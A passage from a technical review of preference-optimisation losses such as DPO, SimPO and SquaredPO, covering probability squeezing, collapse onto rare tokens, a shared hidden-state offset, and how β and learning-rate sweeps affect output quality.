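$$z_r \to z_r - \eta(1-p_r), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \;\; \text{for every other token } i$$

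Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. Here is the effect of one large step, with η = 2, on three invented tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| B | 25% | 12.7% | 48.4% |
| C | 5% | 0.2% | 6.5% |

Pushing down C frees less than five percentage points, but A gains 17 because B also loses half its probability. The push against C would make B less likely even if B were the preferred token. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead raises both B and C. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of probability on the most likely output the squeezing effect. It helps explain why DPO often works better on answers the policy has just written than on answers from another source, since the policy is likely to give its own rejected answers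 a reasonable probability.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, so the researchers checked the prediction in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and several kinds of unrelated text. All of these lost probability during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

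*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter model. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 nats and that of rejected answers fell by 26.35, so the margin between them grew by more than 14 nats. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the most likely output rose by 5.85 nats.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could cause loops, because a distribution concentrated on a few tokens makes repeated phrases more likely to be sampled. Their measurements show the concentration, but the claim that it causes loops is a hypothesis.

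The link to hallucination is weaker still and concerns SFT, during which the preferred answer to one training question also became more likely as a reply to other questions. A model could therefore answer with facts that belong to a different question, but Ren and Sutherland present this explanation, too, as hypothetical.

A small arithmetic experiment shows more directly how DPO might strengthen a mistake. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to prefer five correct answers to 11 × 12 over five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely answer out of the pairs. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted answer. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, DPO could make that error more frequent even though no labeller preferred it.

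### The "textt" run

Squeezing favours tokens that already have high probability under the starting model, so it does not easily explain why a model would repeat "textt". Li and colleagues studied this failure in their October 2026 preprint, *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of answers for a driving agent. Each list ranked four answers by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. It favoured the best answer over the other three, then the second-best over the remaining two, and so on.

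On 600 unseen lists, the model gave the best answer the highest score 99.5% of the time and ordered pairs of answers correctly more than 94% of the time. Within 504 training steps, however, 96% of its samples were degenerate. Li and colleagues found that about 89% of the probability that training took from tokens the starting model favoured went to "textt", a token the starting model had ranked as very unlikely.

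They repeated the training with 17 base models from several families and reported collapse in 14. The table shows six of these models, with training budgets as multiples of the original 504 steps.

| Starting model | Budget | Released probability on the top token | Degenerate samples | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| Mistral-7B | 1× | 95% | 100% | a string of slashes and asterisks |
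| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3× | 27% | 80% | forms of "collision" |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6× | 44% | 11% | no single rare token |

Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability, even when few samples were degenerate. Their 14 collapsed runs include three with few degenerate samples, those of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and the smallest Qwen model. In the other 11, most of the samples examined were degenerate or kept returning to one word.

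The low figures for degenerate samples can understate the problem. In some runs, the model began repeating the rare token only after the visible answer had ended, so a test with a length limit would miss it.

### A shift that moves both answers together

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the final hidden state. They ran the starting model and the trained model over the same rejected answers and subtracted one hidden state from the other at every position. Most of the difference was the same at every position of every answer. They call the average difference the common-mode offset, which amounts to a single vector that training adds throughout.

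The offsets of individual rejected answers pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity above 0.97 in each of the six measured runs (identical directions give 1). The offsets for preferred answers were also closely aligned with those for rejected answers, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

A common shift can do great damage while hardly affecting a ranking loss. The log-probability of the token y at a given position is

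$$\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

If the shift raises the logit of "textt" until it dominates the sum, the log-probability of every other token falls by roughly the same amount. This happens in both preferred and rejected answers, so the margin between them barely changes.

The researchers confirmed this by adding only the measured offset to the starting model. On the driving lists, this lowered the average score of the preferred answers by 65.1 nats per token and that of the rejected answers by 65.2. In a comparable run on UltraFeedback, a large set of general chat preferences, the scores fell by 14.5 and 15.2 nats. In the fully trained driving model, changes specific to each position made up for part of the fall in the preferred answers' score.

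A supervised run without any ranking loss also produced a shared shift, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss made the shift larger and directed it towards particular tokens.

### Four tests of cause and effect

Finding the shift in collapsed models does not prove that it caused the collapse. Li and colleagues therefore manipulated it in four ways.

- They split the trained model's change into the common offset and the part specific to each position, and added each part separately to the starting model. The offset alone made the rare token the likeliest choice at nearly every position in the rejected answers. The position-specific part rarely did.
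- They hid the offset from the loss during training, by subtracting it before computing the rejected answers' scores. The Llama-2 driving run then finished without one token taking over, although most of the offset's length remained.
- They injected the learned offset into an untrained copy of the model. The rare token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, whereas random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When they removed only the part that pointed at the original token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
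- They subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits from the collapsed Llama-2 model while it was writing. The share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset caused the collapse in the Llama-2 driving run, since adding it produced the failure and removing it stopped the failure. The repaired model continued text normally but was not a good assistant, because it had never learned to produce the answer format in the training data.

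### The threshold for collapse

A growing shift in the logits doesn't change the most likely token until it exceeds that token's lead in the starting model. Suppose the starting model's top token leads a rare token by 17.5 nats, the median lead in the UltraFeedback runs. Raising the rare token's logit by 10 nats relative to the top token leaves their order unchanged, but raising it by 20 nats makes the rare token the most likely.

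Li and colleagues define the dose as the gain divided by the lead, so these two shifts have doses of 0.57 and 1.14. In 510 snapshots of training runs, the rare token never led at more than half of the positions while the median dose was below one. A gradual change inside the model then caused a sudden change in its text. Once the rare token began to take over, it usually went from leading at fewer than 10% of positions to more than half within 100 steps, and always within 300.

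A dose above one is necessary for collapse onto a single token, but not sufficient. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the word fragment "e" reached 2.75, but "e" ranked first at only 29% of positions and the samples stayed nearly as fluent as those of the starting model. Models are often more prone to collapse onto rare tokens because these tokens' output vectors are unusually long, so the same shift raises their logits more. But on UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary fragment "Conf", so the token does not have to be rare.

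### How large a margin each loss demands

Whether the dose passes one depends partly on how long the loss keeps pushing two answers apart. A logistic ranking loss never stops completely. Once the margin multiplied by β reaches 5, though, the pair's influence on training has fallen to about 1% of what it was at zero margin. Li and colleagues treat this as the stopping point and call the corresponding margin per token the loss's demand. For the three losses at their usual settings, the demands are

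$$\text{per-token ranking: } \frac{5}{0.12} \approx 42, \qquad \text{SimPO: } \frac{5}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5} = 2.4, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{5}{0.1 \times 182} \approx 0.3$$

SimPO's extra term comes from its built-in target margin of 1. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer instead of averaging them. Answers in this dataset average 182 tokens, so each token needs to contribute only a small part of the margin.

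To meet a requirement of 0.3 nats, a typical token of the preferred answer must gain about 1.3 times as much probability, relative to the reference model, as a typical token of the rejected one. For SimPO, typical tokens of the preferred answer must be about 11 times as probable as those of the rejected answer. For per-token ranking, the factor is above 10^18. Because per-token ranking uses averaging, its β of 0.12 corresponds to a DPO β of less than 0.001, far below DPO's 0.1.

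The researchers trained models with each loss on the same UltraFeedback pairs. With a reward model not used in training, they then compared each model's answers with those of the model it had started from.

| Loss and starting model | Budget | Demand (nats) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
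| Per-token ranking with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO after SFT, Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO after SFT, Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
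| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO did not collapse even after nine passes over the data. Its reference model doesn't explain this, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its low demand.

That explanation fits the usual settings but seems incomplete. SimPO's demand is far below the 17.5-nat lead, yet long training on all parameters took its dose past the threshold. The researchers also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, where the formula gives a demand of about 92 nats, and the dose still did not pass the threshold. The length of training matters, and some other difference between adding log-probabilities and averaging them must matter too.

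Most of the collapse results come from an unusually aggressive setting, per-token ranking with a demand of 42 nats, and most runs started from base models that had not been through SFT. The researchers ran two extra random seeds for the main settings and only one seed for everything else. The evidence therefore shows that a ranking loss can cause this failure, but gives little indication of how often it occurs in ordinary chat models.

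### Word salad that a repetition count misses

The two runs that applied SimPO after SFT are closer to normal practice. They used a public SFT model and recommended settings from SimPO's developers. Between the base budget and three times that budget, held-out pairwise accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.75 and the share of degenerate samples fell from 1.3% to zero, but the win rate against the SFT model dropped from 63% to 34%.

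The samples had drifted from normal language without becoming repetitive. Their negative log-likelihood under the SFT model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token, so the SFT model's probability for a typical token fell from about 26% to 2%. Li and colleagues describe strings of unrelated words in the SimPO runs from base models. Ranking accuracy and repetition both improved, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have missed the drift.

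Unlike in the collapse onto "textt", the released probability here spreads thinly across the vocabulary instead of concentrating on one token. Adding SimPO's offset alone to the starting model did not reproduce the word salad, so the offset does not explain it. The missing SFT stage cannot fully account for the damage in the base-model runs either, because DPO from the same starting point won about two thirds of comparisons.

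### Better ranking, worse answers

Li and colleagues compared held-out pairwise accuracy with win rate across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback. These runs were all versions of one model, unlike the 17 base models in the collapse experiment. Runs with higher accuracy tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The correlation was −0.79 with a second reward model.

The correlation mostly reflects two clusters of runs. Six runs, using DPO or a loss that directly supported the preferred answer's probability, had ranking accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 and won 52% to 68% of comparisons. The other 11 had accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76 and won only 6% to 26%. Among those 11, the correlation is about −0.3 on the rounded published figures, so the result does not show that each gain in ranking accuracy makes the text worse. Still, choosing the run with the highest accuracy would have selected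 a SimPO run with one of the lowest win rates, 7%.

Reward model scores are an imperfect measure of answer quality, and the base Llama-2 is a weak baseline because it has no instruction tuning. Li and colleagues therefore use these win rates only to compare runs with one another.

The offset itself might provide an earlier warning. In seven of nine models that collapsed, the token that eventually dominated the output was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps beforehand. Ranking accuracy had levelled off long before and did not signal the collapse.

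But the researchers read this signal from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Healthy runs also have a list of eight tokens, so a practical alarm would need a threshold tested on new training runs. The alarm might also miss word salad, because the offset raised no token by more than 4.3 nats in the long SimPO run after SFT.

### Supporting the preferred answer

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term for the preferred answer to the ranking loss. This breaks the symmetry in the toy example, because the new term penalises a fall from 0.30 to 0.10. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate further. The related method DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability drops below its value in the reference model.

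Li and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which hides the offset from the loss and penalises either its size or its effect on the vocabulary. All runs started from Llama-2 and used the driving lists at three times the base budget. With DPO-Positive, one rare token still took 81% of the released probability, and 24% of samples were degenerate. With the SFT term alone, the rare token took 71%, but only 2% of samples were degenerate. Their own method, which also included the SFT term, cut the largest share to 20%, which went to an ordinary token, but 6% to 12% of its samples were degenerate.

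The UltraFeedback results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the SFT term. Offset control with a full-strength SFT term won 65% of comparisons against the starting model, about the same as the SFT term without offset control (64%). Reducing the SFT term to a tenth of that strength while keeping offset control lowered the win rate to 52%. Offset control can prevent collapse onto one token, but it does not keep the text good by itself, as its win rate without the SFT term was 17%.

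Penalties can also replace one problem with another. At six times the base budget, penalties on two OLMo models shifted much of the freed probability to punctuation and to ending the text early. A further penalty fixed this in one model, but the other began to cycle through forms of a word.

### Softening the push on rejected answers

Other remedies change how training treats rejected answers. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty on these answers, after finding that the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers both turned negative as the margin grew. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the downward push on a rejected answer that is already very unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss but changes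 the optimiser, to limit the rapid growth of errors that lowering an answer's probability can cause.

Ren and Sutherland instead changed the stage before DPO. They ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began lowering their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than a normally trained one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. These results fit the squeezing account, although it is counterintuitive to start by training a model to write answers that people disliked.

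A more theoretical approach replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) write the penalty in terms of t, the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. KL divergence uses the function t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a faulty optimisation problem that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best solution to that problem cuts those answers, including the preferred ones, to 37% of their original probability or less.

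Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when an answer's probability has not changed (t = 1). In the loss, β is divided by t separately for each answer, so it doubles when an answer's probability halves. A modest fall in the rejected answer's probability then produces a large margin, and training on that pair soon slows down. In the toy example, the displaced outcome would bring the SquaredPO loss almost to zero at β = 0.1, so training would have nearly stopped before the rejected answer's probability fell to 1%.

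Pipano and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO therefore prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model, although the researchers used settings suited to DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

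SquaredPO reduced displacement without eliminating it. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The main comparison covers one model and one dataset. The proof shows that a function with its minimum at or above t = 1 is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

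### Training against loops

DPO can also reduce repetition when the pairs target it directly. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), developers collected requests that tended to make their 7-billion-parameter model loop. They built about 7,000 pairs, each with a normal answer preferred over a looping one. On a test set chosen to provoke repetitions and cycles, repetitions appeared in 0.42% of answers after DPO and cycles in 3.55%. The corresponding rates for a 29-billion-parameter model were 2.42% and 8.71%, which the developers describe as a significant reduction.

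*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) applied DPO to three recurring faults in a deployed system. The training examples repeated text 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and those with 8 or 16 repetitions, or a mixture, worked best. Three passes over the data reduced the repetition rates from 13–30% to zero, from 60% to 2%, and from 45% to zero. The tests covered only 25 to 30 cases per fault. A model that loops on a tenth of such cases would still have about a 4% chance of completing 30 independent ones without looping.

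These results fit the squeezing account. A loop that a model often produces is a likely answer for it, so making the loop less likely moves probability to the alternatives, as in the column of the squeezing table where A becomes less likely. A looping answer is also easy to tell apart from a normal one, unlike two refusals. However, a low repetition count after this kind of training confirms only that the loops have gone.

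## Sweeps of β and the learning rate

The settings that developers choose before training starts strongly affect whether preference optimisation improves or damages a model. Developers usually look for harmful values with a sweep, a series of training runs that are identical except for one or two settings. They most often vary β and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model's parameters.

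### SimPO's recommended settings

SimPO's developers warn that a learning rate of 1e-5 can make a model write incoherent sentences or completely repetitive answers. They consider the learning rate the most important setting and suggest trying 3e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6, which are all at least ten times smaller.

SimPO's loss contains two more settings, β and γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)] - \gamma\big)$$

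ℓ(y) is an answer's average log-probability per token. The ratio γ/β is the gap in ℓ between the preferred and rejected answers, in nats per token, at which a pair's influence on training has fallen to half its maximum. At that gap, a typical token of the preferred answer is 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one if the ratio is 0.8, and 1.35 times as probable if it is 0.3.

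Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) recommended a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 in *SimPO*. The developers now add that a β of about 10 may work better, and suggest γ/β ratios of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. The four main models they released have ratios of 0.12, 0.5, 0.56 and 0.8, all outside that range, so the advice is better treated as a starting point than as a measured optimum.

The evidence for these ranges comes mostly from chat benchmarks run on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, held-out ranking accuracy kept rising, but the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred answers, and they say this can eventually make the model degenerate. Replacing the average log-probability with the sum led to long, repetitive answers and cut one Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate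 from 21.5% to 11.9%.

There is much less evidence about the point at which output breaks down. The warning about a learning rate of 1e-5 includes no repetition rate, so it reflects practical experience and doesn't establish a threshold. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in properly tuned runs, although they acknowledge that a model trained without a reference model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

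Other researchers have needed different learning rates. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) used SimPO with the same β and γ on two models, but settled on a learning rate of 1e-6 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 8e-6 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The second value is close to the one in the warning. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a model did not learn at 1e-6 with a β of 10, so the researchers doubled the learning rate. *Dr. SoW* (2024) retuned SimPO on every dataset, citing the method's "training instability".

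β is difficult to tune partly because it changes the relative influence of different pairs as well as the overall size of updates. *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out that a larger β strengthens the push from pairs the model orders wrongly and weakens the push from pairs it already separates well. With γ at zero, the push from a pair is β·σ(−βm), where m is the gap per token. Raising β from 2 to 10 increases the push from 1.5 to 9.9 for a pair that is wrong by half a nat, and reduces it from 0.54 to 0.07 for a pair that is right by half a nat. The effect of β therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. A larger β would also give more influence to mislabelled pairs that the model orders against their labels.

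### Thirteen values of β on three models

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a much finer sweep of DPO, with 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three base models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and took 200 steps with four pairs at a time, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

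Pollanen then tested five abilities with 14 short probes. Each probe compares the average per-token log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, and a positive score means the model favours the correct one. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B.

| β | Logic | Format | Negation | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | +3.75 | 6.7 |
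| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | +3.83 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | +3.66 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | +3.48 | 4.5 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | +2.02 | 8.3 |

The logic score was positive at only three values of β, all near 0.01. At the edges of this range, runs that differed only in random seed could produce scores with opposite signs. A developer who chose the β with the largest margin would have picked 0.1, which had the worst negation score and one of the worst logic scores.

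The logic score is an average over only three questions. At β = 0.01 their scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the small positive average comes from one question. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest positive score in the table, so the dip at 0.009 could easily be noise. Five further runs at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29. This is better evidence that Mistral-7B's score is positive there, but it is far from the main run's +0.04.

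The other two models showed no such jump. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. Across the 13 values of β, LLaMA-2-7B's preference margin and logic score had a correlation of −0.91. The correlation doesn't measure how far the score fell as the margin grew, and the fall may have been slight, since Pollanen describes the score as "frozen".

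Pollanen also argues that benchmarks can hide the damage, because Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02, where its logic score was "strongly negative". But the full results list that score as −0.02, which is close to zero and higher than in most other runs.

### Lowering β after training at a higher value

Pollanen next tested whether a model recovers when β is lowered. One group of Mistral-7B runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The average logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second (p = 0.032 in a paired test over five seeds). The format score was also lower in the second group, at −1.02 compared with −0.76 (p = 0.021).

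The paper calls this hysteresis, a physics term for a system's state depending on its history. But the second group also had twice as much training, and no group spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01. Longer training alone might have caused the loss, as it did in the SimPO runs whose win rate fell when the amount of training tripled.

The statistical evidence is also modest. A rank-based test gives p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. Pollanen tested three abilities, and a standard correction for multiple tests would put all three p-values above 0.05. The result is a good reason to check a model after changing β, but it doesn't establish that a high β does permanent damage.

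The probes also test which of two answers a model prefers, not whether it hallucinates. A model can prefer the right answer and write neither, as the "textt" model did. The study shows that small changes in β can alter these preferences, but it doesn't count invented facts or broken answers.

### Why a larger β has two meanings

Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure", but in the derivation of DPO it has the opposite effect, holding the policy closer to the reference model. Both descriptions appear in other work. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) treats a higher β as a stronger KL penalty, whereas *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a larger β can cause overly aggressive updates.

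Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, traces the confusion to the gradient, the quantity that determines each training step. Let Δ be the preference margin before multiplication by β. The strength with which a pair pushes Δ upwards is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The β in front of σ scales the push. At the start of training the margin Δ is zero, so the push is exactly β/2, and doubling β doubles it. The β inside σ determines how soon the push fades as Δ grows. With a larger β it fades at a smaller margin, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A short run may therefore show mainly the stronger initial push, while a run that trains to convergence shows the policy staying closer to the reference model.

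Kruzhilov combines the two by assuming that training effectively stops once the push drops below some small value τ. The margin at that point is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

When β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start and the model hardly changes. The formula gives these margins for τ = 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate from one experiment.

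| β | Margin at which training stops (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

Raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 therefore moves the model further from its reference, while raising it from 0.003 to 0.1 brings the model closer again. A sweep of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the predicted shape. The model's KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the model barely changed at the smallest values of β. The absolute margins in the table are only illustrative, because Kruzhilov fitted the shape of the curve and adjusted its height separately.

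This may also help explain why DPO did not collapse in the *ECHO* experiments even at β = 0.0003. Minimising the loss at that β would in principle require an enormous margin, but the gradient may have been too weak to produce it.

The effect of β depends on the optimiser. Kruzhilov's main sweep used plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of the factor of β in the gradient. Kruzhilov still found weak updates under AdamW when β was very small. Pollanen also used AdamW, so a larger β may not have meant more pressure in that sweep. Measuring each run's KL divergence would have settled the question.

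### Margins and losses that hide the distance

The same ambiguity affects the margins in Pollanen's results. The paper calls the margin the quantity that DPO optimises, but doesn't say whether it includes the factor of β. If it does, the underlying gap in log-probability was 2,800 nats at β = 0.0005 and 83 nats at β = 0.1, so the low-β run separated the answers 34 times as widely. If it doesn't, the gaps were 1.4 and 8.3 nats, and the high-β run separated them about six times as widely.

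If the reported margin includes the factor β, raising β increases the margin even when the policy's separation of the answers stays the same. A logic score that fell slightly across the sweep could then correlate strongly with the margin even if that separation had no effect on logic. Multiplication by β can't explain everything, since Mistral-7B's reported margin fell when β rose from 0.008 to 0.009. Still, the correlation of −0.91 can't support a causal claim until someone checks whether the margin includes β.

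The training loss is also unreliable for comparing runs, because it depends only on β times the margin Δ. A run with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 nats has the same loss, 0.313, as a run with β = 0.02 and a margin of 50. Kruzhilov produced such a pair on UltraFeedback by halving the learning rate when β doubled. The validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence from the reference model was about three times the other's, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten.

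Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This leaves the best policy the same, but β no longer changes the size of the first steps, and the loss follows the actual margin. Kruzhilov presents this as a clearer way to set up training and doesn't claim that it beats well-tuned DPO.

### The best setting depends on the data and the model

The loss also suggests why a β that works well on one dataset can work badly on another. In the earlier example, where 73% of labellers agreed, the margin with the lowest DPO loss was 1/β. With 99% agreement, it rises to 4.6/β. At the same β, training on data with higher labeller agreement therefore moves the policy much further from its reference model.

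The β-DPO method (2024) adjusts β during training. According to Kruzhilov, it adapts β to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the examples. This could help when a dataset mixes clear and doubtful pairs, although the method still has to estimate which pairs are doubtful.

In the broadest recent test of how settings transfer, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of pairwise comparisons. The best setting was 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst was roughly 119 points below it and gave a worse model than skipping DPO.

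Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the shared part of the grid with UltraFeedback in place of their original preference data. They scored the previously chosen setting on a scale from 0 (the best setting in the grid) to 1 (the worst).

| Model size (parameters) | Cost of reusing the setting chosen on the first dataset |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
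| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes either. On chat benchmarks, the rankings of settings were similar among the two smallest models and among the three larger ones, but the correlation between the two groups was always negative. A sweep on a small model can therefore be misleading about which settings work best for a large one.

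Validation loss was a poor guide for choosing β and the learning rate. Picking the setting with the lowest loss lowered chat benchmark scores by 0.62 on average, and for the smallest model that setting performed worst. Losses are not comparable across values of β, but even among runs with the same β, the correlation between lower loss and better overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

These results come from one seed per setting, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. Mahadik and colleagues also used only two datasets, and their best values often lay at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie beyond it. Some tasks are also much less sensitive to both hyperparameters. In the *SFT-DPO Interaction* experiments, which trained a small model to detect paraphrases, results differed only modestly between learning rates and between values of β.

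### Removing β and γ from the loss

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, take a more radical approach and remove β, γ and the reference model from the loss. For each answer they compute the geometric mean of its token probabilities, written p̄, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\,\bar p(y^+) + \bar p(y^-)$$

The push on each answer is proportional to p̄, the typical probability of its tokens. Training therefore pushes down a rejected answer with a p̄ of 50% 50 times as hard as one with a p̄ of 1%. This addresses the squeezing effect. In Xiao and colleagues' Mistral-7B runs, the preferred answers' likelihood fell less than under any of the SimPO settings they compared. They also report gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2.

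The same formula gives only a weak upward push to a preferred answer to which the model assigns a very low probability, so SimPER may be slow to teach the model new behaviour. The phrase "without hyperparameters" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the loss. Developers still have to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training, and SimPO's developers blame the learning rate for repetitive text.

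### Comparing methods after equal tuning

Claims that one method is safer or better than another often rest on unequal tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of searching widely for a new method's best settings, then comparing it with an older method at fixed settings. They searched widely for the best settings of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by answer length. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours and all used one model, Phi-3 Medium.

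The methods were close at their best settings, with DPO winning 47.5% of comparisons against SimPO. DPO's share dropped to 44.3% when the comparison used each method's 75th-percentile run. A developer who can do only a few runs may see a larger difference between the methods than in a comparison of the best models.

The same study shows why a low KL divergence can be misleading. Among somewhat weaker runs, DPO had a lower KL divergence than the other two methods because many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model.

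Tuning every method equally takes many training runs, so most comparisons use shortcuts. *Pre-DPO* (2025) fixed the learning rate at 6e-7, searched seven values of β for DPO, and then tried four other learning rates with the two best values. That takes 15 runs instead of 35 for the full grid, but misses any β that works well only at a different learning rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) avoids this by testing, in most cases, four learning rates for every β and keeping the best. It then plots win rate against KL divergence, so that a method can't look better just because its settings moved the model further from its starting point.

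### Sweeps that look at the text

Most of these sweeps measure win rates, margins or benchmark scores, and few count loops or false statements. Mahadik and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but averaged its score with those of six other benchmarks, so a gain in mathematics could offset a fall in truthfulness.

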